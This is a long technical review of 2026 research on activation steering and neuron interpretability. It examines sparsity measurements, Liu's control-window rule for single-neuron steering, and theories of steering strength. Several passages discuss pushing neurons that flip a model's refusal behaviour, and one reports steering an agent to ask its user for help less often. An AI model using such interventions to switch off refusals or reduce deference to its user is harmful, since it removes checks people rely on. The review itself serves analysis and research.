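The main challenge so far concerns sparsity, the claim that a model needs few of its neurons at any moment. Tigges and colleagues measured this in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network. The test keeps the most active neurons on each token, sets the rest to zero, and finds the smallest number that keeps the rise in prediction error within 2.9%.

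| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed falls with model size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises. The share in Goodfire's own model also depends on the method. Tigges and colleagues reported keeping 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they left an always-on shared expert untouched. With that expert included, inneratom-ai put the share at about 18%, or 12% when ranking all the active neurons together.

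Part of the rise in numbers may come from the test, which is stricter for larger models. They make smaller errors to begin with, so a limit of 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute increase. However, this seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise.

Both results can be true, despite the titles, because counting the neurons a model needs doesn't show whether each one has a single function. A larger model may need more neurons because it represents each token in finer detail, as Cammarata's account of the car neurons would predict. inneratom-ai plan a separate study to test the 90% figure.

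inneratom-ai found one reason for caution about how clean neurons inside experts are. These neurons look unusually selective, but each expert processes only the tokens that the model sends to it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the tokens an expert receives depend much less on word identity.

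### What a clean neuron would mean for control

If Cammarata is right, researchers can often predict which concept pushing a neuron will introduce, and Shone and Dunlap's steering results support this. Searching for gates would then be much faster, since researchers could read descriptions instead of pushing thousands of neurons. But a neuron with a clear meaning can still disrupt the text. For example, a late neuron that promotes a single word has a very clear meaning, yet pushing it hard typically causes repetition.

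Another difficulty is that flipping the answer takes a push far beyond the ordinary activity from which researchers infer a gate's meaning. The number of neurons needed per token gives an estimate of how far. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs 187,000. If they all contributed equally, at right angles to one another, and together made up the whole stream, each contribution would be about 0.2% of the stream's length. The language gate in Qwen3-4B flips the answer at about 34% of the stream's length, so a comparable push in the larger model would be roughly 150 times a typical contribution. Real contributions are very unequal, so this estimate is rough.

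We don't yet know whether a neuron keeps its meaning when pushed that far. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four lengths, including a negative tone at one of them. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt optimized the vectors to do this, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible in ordinary language models, not that it is common among neurons. A neuron's description may therefore be accurate for its normal activity but wrong for a strong push. The census could help settle this if its makers pushed each neuron at all four strengths, even when the strongest reply was incoherent, and checked how often the identity stayed the same.

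## Can coherent control be predicted before the intervention?

A good description of a neuron may tell an experimenter which concept a push will bring in. It doesn't tell them how hard to push, or whether the text will still be coherent when the behaviour flips. Liu's control-window rule addresses both questions:

coherent control exists exactly when trigger < collapse ceiling

Both values are write alignments for pushes of the same sign.

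### A rule that is close to a definition

As Liu concedes, the rule can hardly be wrong, because its two thresholds mark exactly the events that define coherent control. It is useful for prediction only if the thresholds can be estimated before the intervention, so the empirically testable part of the rule is its forecasts of those thresholds.

The trigger forecast depends mainly on the kind of behaviour. Liu expects about 0.3 for a change of language or arithmetic operation, 0.45 for refusal and 0.6 for answer templates, with higher values in early layers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* provides some independent support for forecasting by behaviour, since it found that the size of a side effect depends largely on which behaviour is affected.

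A neuron's weights affect the forecast collapse dose but not the forecast ceiling. If text collapses at m times the coherence budget B, the collapse dose is mB, but the write alignment at that dose is m/√(1 + m²), which doesn't depend on B. Two neurons in the same layer therefore get the same forecast ceiling. For one such pair in Qwen2.5-3B, the forecast was 0.88 for both neurons, and the measured ceilings were 0.81 and 0.76.

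The value of m comes from the random neurons that Liu had already pushed until the output collapsed in each model. The paper describes the window as "computed before any intervention, from the weights and a single generic forward pass", but the forecast for a neuron comes before any intervention on that neuron and after many on others in the same model.

### The test on fifteen neurons

Liu recorded forecasts for fifteen refusal neurons in five models, none of which had contributed to the rule, and then pushed each one:

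| Forecast | Result | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Controllable | 9 |
| Controllable | Not controllable | 3 |
| Not controllable | Controllable | 1 |
| Not controllable | Not controllable | 2 |

Eleven forecasts were right. Always guessing "controllable" would have got ten right, and a forecaster with a two-in-three chance of being right on each neuron would get at least eleven right about 40% of the time. Guessing "controllable, except in Gemma" would have got twelve right, and requires knowing only that intervening on random neurons in Gemma collapses the text early.

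Liu calls all four wrong forecasts consistent with the rule. Two of the neurons were in late layers and never changed the behaviour. A third changed at most 25% of replies, just short of the threshold for control. Liu expected the fourth to fail because it had wrecked the text in an earlier experiment that used one fixed strength, but tests across a range of calibrated doses found some that controlled the behaviour and kept the text coherent. These explanations may all be right, but the rule compares measured thresholds, so almost any result would be consistent with it, and this agreement is not evidence for the forecasts.

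Because eleven is so close to ten, Liu treats the error in the forecast ceiling as the main result. The error averages 0.14 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23) across fourteen neurons; the fifteenth had no forecast ceiling. It averages about 0.07 for the ten neurons in the first 80% of the network and 0.31 for the four deeper ones. Correcting the ceiling that came from the wrong sign of push lowers the 0.31 to 0.25.

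Liu doesn't compare these errors with those of a simpler forecast. An obvious one is 0.83 for every neuron, which corresponds to collapse at 1.5 times the budget, and 0.30 in Gemma:

| Ceiling forecast | Average error, 14 neurons | Average error, first 80% of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Liu's forecast, adjusted for model and depth | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.83, or 0.30 in Gemma | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The adjustments therefore added nothing in this sample. The budget is still useful because it converts a ceiling into a dose, and a single raw dose for all neurons would do much worse. However, alignment changes slowly at high doses, so an error of 0.07 in the forecast ceiling means a large error in the dose. For example, a forecast of 0.82 implies collapse at 1.43 times the budget, but if the true ceiling is 0.75, the text collapses at 1.13 times the budget, a dose 21% smaller.

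The paper doesn't report an average error for its trigger forecasts, but its table gives both a forecast and a measured trigger for nine neurons, and the errors average 0.13. The forecast was 0.45 for eight of them and 0.60 for the one in an early layer, while the measured triggers range from 0.22 to 0.70. Guessing 0.45 for all nine would give an average error of 0.15. A forecast of 0.45 corresponds to a dose of about 0.50 times the budget, and the measured triggers correspond to doses of 0.23 to 0.98 times the budget, so the forecast dose can be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction.

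Such errors rarely changed the verdict. Outside Gemma and the last layers, most ceilings were near 0.8, above even the highest trigger, so a trigger forecast of 0.2 would have led to the same verdict as one of 0.7. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether anyone can forecast triggers.

### Neurons that have no trigger

The choice of neurons limits the test more than the sample size does. All fifteen were already candidates for controlling refusal, so the test did not measure whether the rule can distinguish neurons that control refusal from ordinary ones.

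The rule probably couldn't predict which neurons in a layer give coherent control. Its forecasts depend only on the model, the layer and the behaviour, so every neuron in the language gate's layer would get a trigger near 0.3 and a ceiling near 0.8, and would count as controllable. Yet none of the ten random neurons Liu pushed in that layer switched the language. None of ten in the multiplication neuron's layer switched the operation either, so the rule would have been wrong about all twenty.

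A neuron can pass a screen for activity related to the behaviour and still have no usable window. Liu rejected thirteen of eighteen further refusal candidates in Llama-3.1-8B for this reason. So although Liu could reply that the rule is only for screened neurons, that restriction doesn't guarantee a window. A better test would mix screened and random neurons, use a harmless behaviour such as language, and check whether the forecasts separate the neurons that control it from those that don't.

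### Collapses far below the forecast

Liu specified two results that would refute the rule. The first is a neuron that gives no coherent control even though its measured trigger lies below its predicted ceiling. The second is output that collapses "far below its family- and depth-calibrated ceiling". According to the paper, none of the fifteen neurons produced either result.

It is hard to see how a neuron could produce the result that involves a trigger. Liu counts a flip only while the text is coherent, so any neuron with a measured trigger has already shown coherent control. The test of early collapse therefore matters more, and three late-layer neurons come close to failing it:

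| Model | Predicted ceiling | Measured ceiling | Collapse dose as a share of the predicted dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.78 | 0.46 | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.27 | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 31% |

Pushing the two Qwen neurons never changed the behaviour at any dose that left the output coherent, because so few layers remained after the push. Liu therefore classes them as "decoupled". Without a response, there is no trigger to compare with the ceiling. Liu reports having defined this category in advance rather than adding it later to save the rule.

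This reasoning explains why the Qwen neurons don't count as failures involving a trigger. It doesn't address the early-collapse condition, which requires only that the text collapse far below the forecast dose, with or without a trigger. Both neurons seem to meet that condition as written. An appendix describes them as "genuine low-ceiling outcomes", which rules out a measurement with the wrong sign. A shortage of later layers might explain why the behaviour didn't respond, but not why the text collapsed at a quarter of the expected dose.

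The best defence is that "far below" is not defined numerically and that collapse doses vary a lot. For random neurons in these two models, the standard deviations of the collapse dose were 36% and 32% of the mean. If the same spread applies around the forecasts, the Qwen2.5-3B neuron collapsed 1.6 standard deviations below its forecast and the Qwen3-4B neuron 2.3 below. Neither gap is astonishing, but a forecast this loose rules out very little.

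The Gemma neuron's early collapse is harder to explain as ordinary variation between neurons. Gemma's random neurons varied by only 9%, so this one collapsed nearly eight standard deviations earlier than predicted. The error attracted less attention because Liu had forecast that the neuron would not be controllable, and that forecast is still correct if the ceiling is even lower. Restricting the rule to the first 80% of the network would exclude all three cases. These results make that restriction reasonable, but it would need to be tested on new neurons.

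### Failed attempts to forecast the trigger

Liu tried several ways to work out an individual neuron's trigger and reports that they failed.

Liu tested whether small pushes could give an early sign of a flip by pushing refusal neurons at relative doses up to 0.45 and adding up how far each push moved the model along a measure of refusal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average response was 0.16 for known controllers and 0.13 for random neurons from the same layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.13 and 0.12. One random neuron responded more strongly than three of the four controllers did. An earlier comparison appeared to separate the groups only because its comparison neurons came from early layers.

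A plateau would produce this result, since a response that stays flat up to the edge doesn't indicate how far away the edge is. The measure could also have been insensitive. A relative dose of 0.45 brings the alignment to 0.41, and some of the refusal neurons in the fifteen-neuron test had already flipped the behaviour by that dose. Liu mentions other measures that might work better, including a trained classifier and the gap between token scores.

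Another attempt used curvature. In the second-order expansion described earlier, a neuron with no initial slope has its trigger at

trigger ≈ √(2 × starting gap / curvature)

For several refusal neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, this predicted triggers between 1.0 and 1.4. The measured triggers were 0.4 to 0.6, and a trigger is an alignment, so it cannot exceed 1. The relation also overstated the effect of curvature. Quadrupling the curvature should halve the trigger, but in the data it lowered the trigger by only 24 to 43%.

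Much of the error came from averaging pushes of both signs. Fits to the controlling sign alone, using the scores at the first token, came closer:

| Behaviour and model | Measured trigger | Estimate from the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Language, Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| Refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.44 |
| Multiplication, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 to 0.4 | no flip |

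For the two refusal neurons, however, the estimates are in the wrong order, and the standard guess of 0.45 is closer for both. The estimates are also not full forecasts, because they became accurate only when the curve included pushes strong enough to cause the flip. A curve fitted only to weak pushes put the trigger too high. The method might still save time, since it needs one token instead of a whole answer.

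Curvature was no better at identifying neurons that control behaviour. Liu scanned 200 neurons in two Qwen models and found some with up to six times the curvature of Llama's multiplication neuron. None of them turned addition into multiplication more often than chance would explain.

Liu repeated the fits at later tokens to check whether the model's own text supplied the missing part of the effect. For the language neuron, the fitted curvature grew by up to about 36% as the model continued its steered answer, which would lower the estimated trigger by 14%. For the refusal neurons the curvature shrank, so no single correction works for both behaviours. This method also needs text that the model has written during the intervention, and by then an experimenter could read the answer instead of predicting it.

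### Forecasts for other kinds of steering

Studies of other steering vectors have had more success, partly because they addressed easier problems. *Look Before You Steer* tried to predict how strongly a sparse-autoencoder feature must be steered to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose directions were close to those of many other features tended to need less steering. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, but no stronger than −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B.

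Crowding helped to rank the features but explained almost none of the variation in the strength itself. The experimenters tried only eight strengths, which makes exact prediction difficult. For most of the models, they had also discarded features that failed to shift the output in a preliminary test. They were therefore ranking features already known to have an effect, so the study doesn't address the problem of neurons with no trigger. The same calculation would be easy to run on neurons' write directions.

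Any such predictor should also have to outperform a simple one. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) is designed to test whether geometry and related measures predict side effects better than how often, or how strongly, a feature is active.

Choosing a layer may be easier than choosing a vector. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites work by Billa that measured, without any training, how sensitive each layer is to a disturbance. Across 26 layers in five model families, sensitivity correlated at −0.71 with how well steering worked, so the more sensitive layers tended to be worse places to steer.

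Some of the most detailed predictions are made after steering has begun. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts. They trained a classifier to predict whether an answer would lack the concept, express it coherently or fail to address the prompt coherently. The classifier compares the model's internal states with and without steering over at most the first six tokens. With steering vectors computed from average differences, its macro-F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) proposes a check that can run only once the answer is finished.

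Fan and colleagues found that excessive steering was the easiest outcome to predict, which fits Liu's view that collapse is more predictable than control. They also found that for some concepts, a small increase in strength took the model from no visible effect to incoherence, leaving almost no range of strengths that gave control. Steering succeeded in only 11 to 23% of attempts, depending on the model and method, so always predicting control would have been wrong most of the time.

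### Independent tests of single neurons

No other group seems to have repeated the fifteen-neuron test. Liu announces a companion paper that will screen thousands of neurons and a separate, fuller mathematical account, but neither appears to have come out by early December 2026. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) is the nearest outside check. It cites replications in which many published single-neuron effects proved fragile or nonspecific, changing with the dose, the model's numerical precision and the test method.

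The goal was to make Qwen3.5-4B play a texting partner who keeps the other person at a distance. The first four neurons tried, all from a public catalogue, failed. One made the text repetitive and incoherent. Another, labelled "Partner", inserted words such as "partner" without changing the character's attitude, which shows that a label can correctly describe the topic a neuron adds without reliably predicting its effect on behaviour.

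Chawla and Dhiman then compared activations on guarded and eager replies. Early versions of this comparison picked out several neurons that had little effect or made the model sound like a help desk. A neuron in layer 9 worked better. Three language models rated how distant the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.1 without a push to 2.8 at a relative dose of 0.3 and 3.2 at 0.4. Random neurons from the same layer, pushed at 0.3, scored between 1.2 and 2.0, so part of the change may come from pushing any neuron.

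The corresponding write alignments are 0.29 and 0.37, close to the triggers for Liu's language and multiplication neurons. But the change was mostly gradual, and the trigger depends on which rating counts as a flip. If a flip is defined as reaching the midpoint rating of 3, the trigger falls between 0.29 and 0.37.

The results fit the ceiling forecast less well. In the same model, Liu found that text collapsed at an average of 1.65 times the budget. Chawla and Dhiman found that coherence had already dropped at 0.5 times the budget with their chosen neuron, and that text collapsed when they pushed a random neuron the other way at the same dose. The collapse with the random neuron came about 2.4 standard deviations below Liu's average. This was only one neuron, with twelve replies at each dose, and the raters were probably stricter than a count of word pairs. But the neuron was in layer 9 of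 32, well inside the part of the network where Liu's ceiling forecasts were most accurate.

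## What general theories of steering explain and leave open

Liu's forecasts for single neurons all relied on calibration experiments. Several theories from 2026 are attempts to derive how a model's output changes with steering strength. Most of them concern steering vectors computed from contrasting prompts. But a neuron's write direction is also a vector added to the residual stream, so any result that holds for every vector applies to neurons too.

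### Why steering can work at moderate doses

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse a simplified language model without layers. It stores one vector for each context and multiplies that vector by a matrix to get the token scores. They assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept, that a context contains tokens of only one concept, and that a token is more likely after contexts of its own concept. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. The steering vector is the average vector for contexts with the target concept minus the average for other contexts.

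Under these assumptions, adding t copies of the steering vector has a simple effect on each token:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(t × k)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The number k is the token's average log probability after target contexts minus its average after the other contexts. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. Here is an invented example with four possible next tokens and joy as the target:

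| Dose t | "joyful" (k = 2) | "glad" (k = 1) | "table" (k = 0) | "grim" (k = −1) | Joy tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 26% | 21% | 38% | 40% |
| 1 | 31% | 34% | 17% | 18% | 65% |
| 2 | 66% | 27% | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

A token gains probability as long as its k is above the current average, and the average rises with the dose. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then fall, as "table" and "glad" do, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier. Only the tokens with the highest k keep gaining. The target concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve. (The paper's prose describes some unrelated concepts as returning to their unsteered probability at large doses, but its formula takes them to zero, like "table" here.)

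The useful range in this example is around t = 1 to 2, where joy words are likely but the probability is still spread over several of them. At t = 4 a single word has 95% of the probability, which would make the text repetitive.

Another theorem shows that a small dose t raises the model's prediction error on its training data by ½t² times the average variance of k. The error has no term proportional to t because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error. The gain in the target concept is at first proportional to t, so it exceeds the rise in error whenever the dose is small enough.

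Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these results on 11 language models with 12 concepts, such as joy and mathematics. Most of the tokens they plotted rose and fell as expected, and concept probability mostly followed an S-shaped curve. Prediction error was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large doses. But for some layers and concepts, a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated. The tokens that dominated at large doses generally had the most extreme k only when steering was applied at the final layer. For earlier layers, the simplified model failed to predict which tokens would dominate, presumably because it has no later layers to transform the steered activations.

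The theory does give a threshold for a push applied after the last block. Only the final readout remains, so the dose at which one token overtakes another is the gap between their scores divided by how much adding one copy of v narrows that gap. Calculating this dose requires only the weights and one forward pass. But changing the top token does not necessarily change the behaviour, and the neurons Liu tested in the latest layers never produced coherent control. The formula also does not account for the ten layers that follow the language gate in Qwen3-4B.

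### The limit at very large doses

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also have a result for real transformers, which holds for any vector added at every token. As the dose grows, the token scores approach those the model's readout would give to the added vector alone. Later blocks receive a normalized stream, so their outputs stay bounded while the added vector grows. Eventually the vector makes up almost the whole stream, and the prompt no longer affects the output.

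For a neuron, this limit is easy to calculate from the weights. It fits Liu's observation that late neurons tend to make the model repeat a particular word. But it doesn't predict where the collapse ceiling is. Suppose the stream has length 120 at the layer of the push, and later blocks add a vector of length 600 at right angles to everything else. A dose of 1.5 times the coherence budget adds a vector of length 180, whose cosine with the final stream is only 0.28. Text in Liu's models typically collapsed at about this dose, even though the output should still be far from its limit.

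Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest dose that doesn't make the output degenerate, then searching below it for the best balance between expressing the concept and preserving output quality. This narrows the search, but researchers still have to find the upper limit by experiment.

### Distance from normal internal states

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that pre-training confines a model's internal states to a small region of the available space, which they call the activation manifold. Later layers have learned to process states in or near this region. If steering moves the residual stream too far from it, those layers process the resulting state badly, and the output deteriorates regardless of which concept the steering vector represents.

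They measure two effects of steering separately. Preference is the model's inclination towards the target concept, and utility is its ability to give a coherent answer to the task. Suppose the model gives a favourable restaurant review a probability of 2% and a matching unfavourable one 6%. Its preference log-odds are ln(2/6), or −1.1. Its utility log-odds use the reviews' combined probability of 8% and are ln(8/92), or −2.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 3% and 1%, preference rises to +1.1 and utility falls to −3.2.

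This can show a concept getting stronger while answers get worse. But the utility measure is narrow, because it counts a good review in different words as a loss. It also uses the probabilities of prepared answers, so it can't detect a loop that develops when the model writes its own text.

The link between distance and quality is a validity factor D, which is 1 when the stream is in the normal region and falls towards 0 outside it:

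D(t) = (1 + (t − t₀)² / L)^(−p)

preference log-odds = (slope × t + start) × D(t) + offset

utility log-odds = start × D(t) + offset

Here t₀ is the dose at which the path crosses the normal region, L sets how far the stream can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Each has separate values for positive and negative doses. The start and offset also differ between the two log-odds formulas.

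These formulas can describe both an open and a closed control window. In one example, the slope is 1, the start is −1, the offset is −0.1, t₀ = 0 and p = 1. With L = 4, the preference log-odds rise from −1.1 without steering to −0.1 at a dose of 1 and +0.4 at a dose of 2, so the preference flips. With L = 0.25, they are only −0.04 at a dose of 2 and never become positive, because validity falls too quickly.

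Xu and colleagues fitted the curves to results from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most cases, whether the experimenters added a vector or made small changes to the weights. However, the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, which Xu and colleagues chose to match results they had already measured, and smooth curves are easy to fit with that much freedom. The fit also doesn't use a measured distance from the manifold, so it doesn't show that distance causes the decline. A stronger test would be to estimate L for a new vector before steering with it.

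Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion residual-stream vectors from ordinary text. After steering Llama models, they added noise to the steered stream and had the diffusion model remove it, which brought the stream closer to a normal state. The answers became more fluent while expressing the concept just as strongly. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods had made the model repeat "the determination of the method", and after the correction it produced a readable sentence. Leaving the normal region therefore seems to cause at least part of the damage. The experiments steered with computed directions rather than single neurons, but a model of normal states might also help rank neurons by how much damage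 pushing them would do.

### Straight pushes and curved paths

The region that a model's internal states normally occupy can be curved, but a steering vector moves the state in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the internal states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which formed a loop in calendar order. When they moved the state along this loop, the answer passed through the days in order. Probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they moved the state straight across the loop, and unrelated tokens sometimes became likelier than any single day.

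A straight push can also cause unintended changes. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers, from which it learned to predict numbers with a similar average and spread. A straight push moved the average of its predictions from 300 to 500 as intended but made them much more spread out, while a curved path largely preserved the spread.

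These methods need the average state for each labelled answer and a known arrangement, such as a line or a loop. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* by learning the geometry, and tested their method on arithmetic tasks with a fixed set of possible answers.

A push on one neuron moves the model's state in a straight line, because the neuron's write direction is fixed. It can't follow a curved path through the model's normal states, which may help explain why some pushes scramble the text before they reach another coherent behaviour. To predict whether a given neuron's push will do this, a researcher would need a map of the normal states around the starting point and around the behaviour the push might reach. So far, such maps cover days, ages and numbers, but not the choice between English and Chinese.

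### Why a linear response gives no reliable threshold

In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) study small pushes using linear response theory from physics, which predicts how a system reacts to a slight disturbance. They choose a measure of the output, such as the score of "Madrid" minus the score of "London" after "The capital of Spain is". For each layer and token, they predict the change in this measure by multiplying the dose by the same kind of gradient score that researchers use to rank neurons. They also use Green functions, which describe how a small disturbance at one layer and token spreads to later ones.

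In GPT-2, an early open model, the predictions worked well for small pushes. At the layer and token the researchers examined most closely, the response mostly stayed within 20% of a straight line over the range they tested. They also tested a meaningful change, adding the difference between the internal states for the Spanish and French versions of the prompt to the Spanish run. The gradient predicted the resulting shift from "Madrid" towards "Paris" quite accurately. Errors grew with the size of the push, and some combinations of layer and token deviated strongly from the prediction.

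A linear approximation doesn't include a threshold, but one can estimate it by extending the line until the new behaviour's score overtakes the old one's. The estimate is reliable only if the response stays linear that far. Suppose the new behaviour starts 2 points behind, and small pushes suggest that it gains 0.05 points for each 0.1 of write alignment. On this estimate, the scores would be equal at an alignment of 4, which is impossible because alignment can't exceed 1. Yet the same neuron could flip the behaviour at 0.3 if the model is on an activation plateau.

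Linear response theory can't predict collapse either, because it assumes that doubling the intervention always doubles the change. Measuring where the response stops being linear shows how far to trust the theory's predictions, but the behaviour may flip well beyond that point or not at all.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also pose the reverse problem of finding the smallest push that would produce a desired change, which is close to the problem of choosing which neuron to push. They give the equations but do not test the search, and their practical method relies on the same linear approximation.

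### Pushes of similar length with different results

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) assumes that disturbing some directions does more harm than disturbing others. Its method, COAST, estimates this harm from how the model's activations normally vary and picks the least disruptive way to reach a chosen alignment. Under this assumption, two vectors of similar length added at the same layer could do different amounts of damage, so collapse would not depend only on how long the added vector is relative to the stream.

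*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tests steering in a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap computed steering vectors for five traits and added multiples of them to the residual stream.

Yap concludes that coherence depends on a vector's direction as well as its length. The comparison given for this is weak. At a multiplier of 3, the autonomy vector still worked while the deference vector caused collapse, but the deference vector is 2.7 times as long, so length alone could explain the difference. Other figures in the study make the case better:

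| Vector | Layer | Multiplier | Length of the push | Tasks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 38% |
| Autonomy | 22 | 3 | 32 | 36% |
| Autonomy | 22 | 5 | 53 | 100% |
| Tool use | 21 | 3 | 72 | 26% |
| Deference | 15 | 3 | 86 | 100% |

The tool-use push was longer than the autonomy push that caused complete collapse one layer later. The residual stream's length probably changes little between neighbouring layers, so the direction of the push must have mattered.

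Even the longest of these pushes may have been small relative to the coherence budget. Yap reports that the tool-use push was 12.8 times the stream's root-mean-square value. If that value is the typical size of a single entry, the push was about 0.28 times the stream's length, since the stream has 2,048 entries. The autonomy vector would then have caused collapse at about 0.2 times the budget, far below the roughly 1.5 times that Liu found for random neurons in most models.

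The share of tasks without a tool call is a poor measure of coherence, because a sensible answer that uses no tools counts as a failure and a model stuck in a loop of web searches counts as coherent. Under the tool-use push, 88% of the tool calls were web searches.

The vectors for tool use and risk-taking come closer to a controlled comparison, because they came from the same layer and had almost the same length (23.8 and 22.5). Linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a trait from internal states, also recognized the two traits about equally well. Yet the tool-use vector made the model act more on its own, while the risk vector made it ask for help less often without doing anything else instead. Length, layer and probe quality therefore did not predict which vector would steer.

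The tool-use results also complicate the idea of a single ceiling. The share of tasks with no tool call rose to 58% at a multiplier of 2, but fell to 26% at 3. If the model was less coherent at 2 than at 3, an experimenter who stopped at the first sign of damage would have missed the multiplier that worked. This pattern needs replication because each multiplier was tested on only 50 tasks.

### Doses that change with the setting

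A steering strength that works in one setting may be too weak or too strong in another. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* measured how refusal changed with the strength of computed steering vectors in six models, both in ordinary chat and in tasks where the model worked as an agent with tools. For each setting, it estimated the strength that produced half of the full effect.

Among the five models with usable curves, the half-effect dose was clearly lower in the agent setting for three, higher for one, and not clearly different for the fifth. A stricter analysis left the increase uncertain. Testing a single dose would have been misleading, because in each of the five curves examined, from four of these models, steering looked stronger in the agent setting at some doses and weaker at others.

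This is a problem for Liu's coordinates as well as for raw doses. The residual stream was 9 to 14% shorter in the agent setting, so the coherence budget was smaller. A smaller budget would lower the half-effect dose in every model, so it can't explain why one model's dose rose. The stream's starting alignment with the steering vector also differed between settings, but correcting for both differences still predicted a change in the wrong direction for that model. Expressing a dose as write alignment therefore may not make a trigger measured in chat valid in other settings. The steering vectors were computed directions, so nobody yet knows whether neurons' triggers move as much.

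The study also tried to predict the shift for a new model. Its predictor had perfectly ranked four models and then five, but it incorrectly forecast an increase in the half-effect dose for Gemma-3-12B, where the dose fell. A perfect ranking of so few models was weak evidence, and a predictor of neuron triggers would also need testing on new models.

Thresholds can vary between prompts too. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves a result for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Each example has its own threshold strength, and if the highest threshold is above the maximum strength that keeps the text coherent, no constant strength works for every example. This is Liu's control-window rule applied to a set of prompts, and it shows why a neuron may flip a behaviour on some prompts without qualifying as a gate. The threshold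 also falls as the number of steps grows, much as the language gate needed a smaller push when Liu allowed longer answers. But these thresholds are derived from assumed dynamics with separate parameters for each example, not from the model's weights.

### From a neuron's weights to a behaviour

The theories would have to distinguish the language gate in Qwen3-4B from the ten random neurons in the same layer that left the answer in English. The large-dose limit can differ between neurons, but it describes text that has already collapsed. The validity formulas could describe the neurons' response curves, but only after someone had measured those curves. Linear response gives each neuron a slope, but the slope may be of little use for predicting what happens at 30% of the budget.

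None of these theories derives from the weights which neuron will flip which behaviour, or at what dose. Running the model with the push on does show this, because it carries the changed stream through every later layer, but that is the experiment itself. A predictive theory would need a shorter calculation that keeps the relevant effects of the later layers at full dose, finds where the behaviour changes, and gives the same answer for most prompts. Liu acknowledges this gap, writing that "a fully first-principles trigger value remains open".
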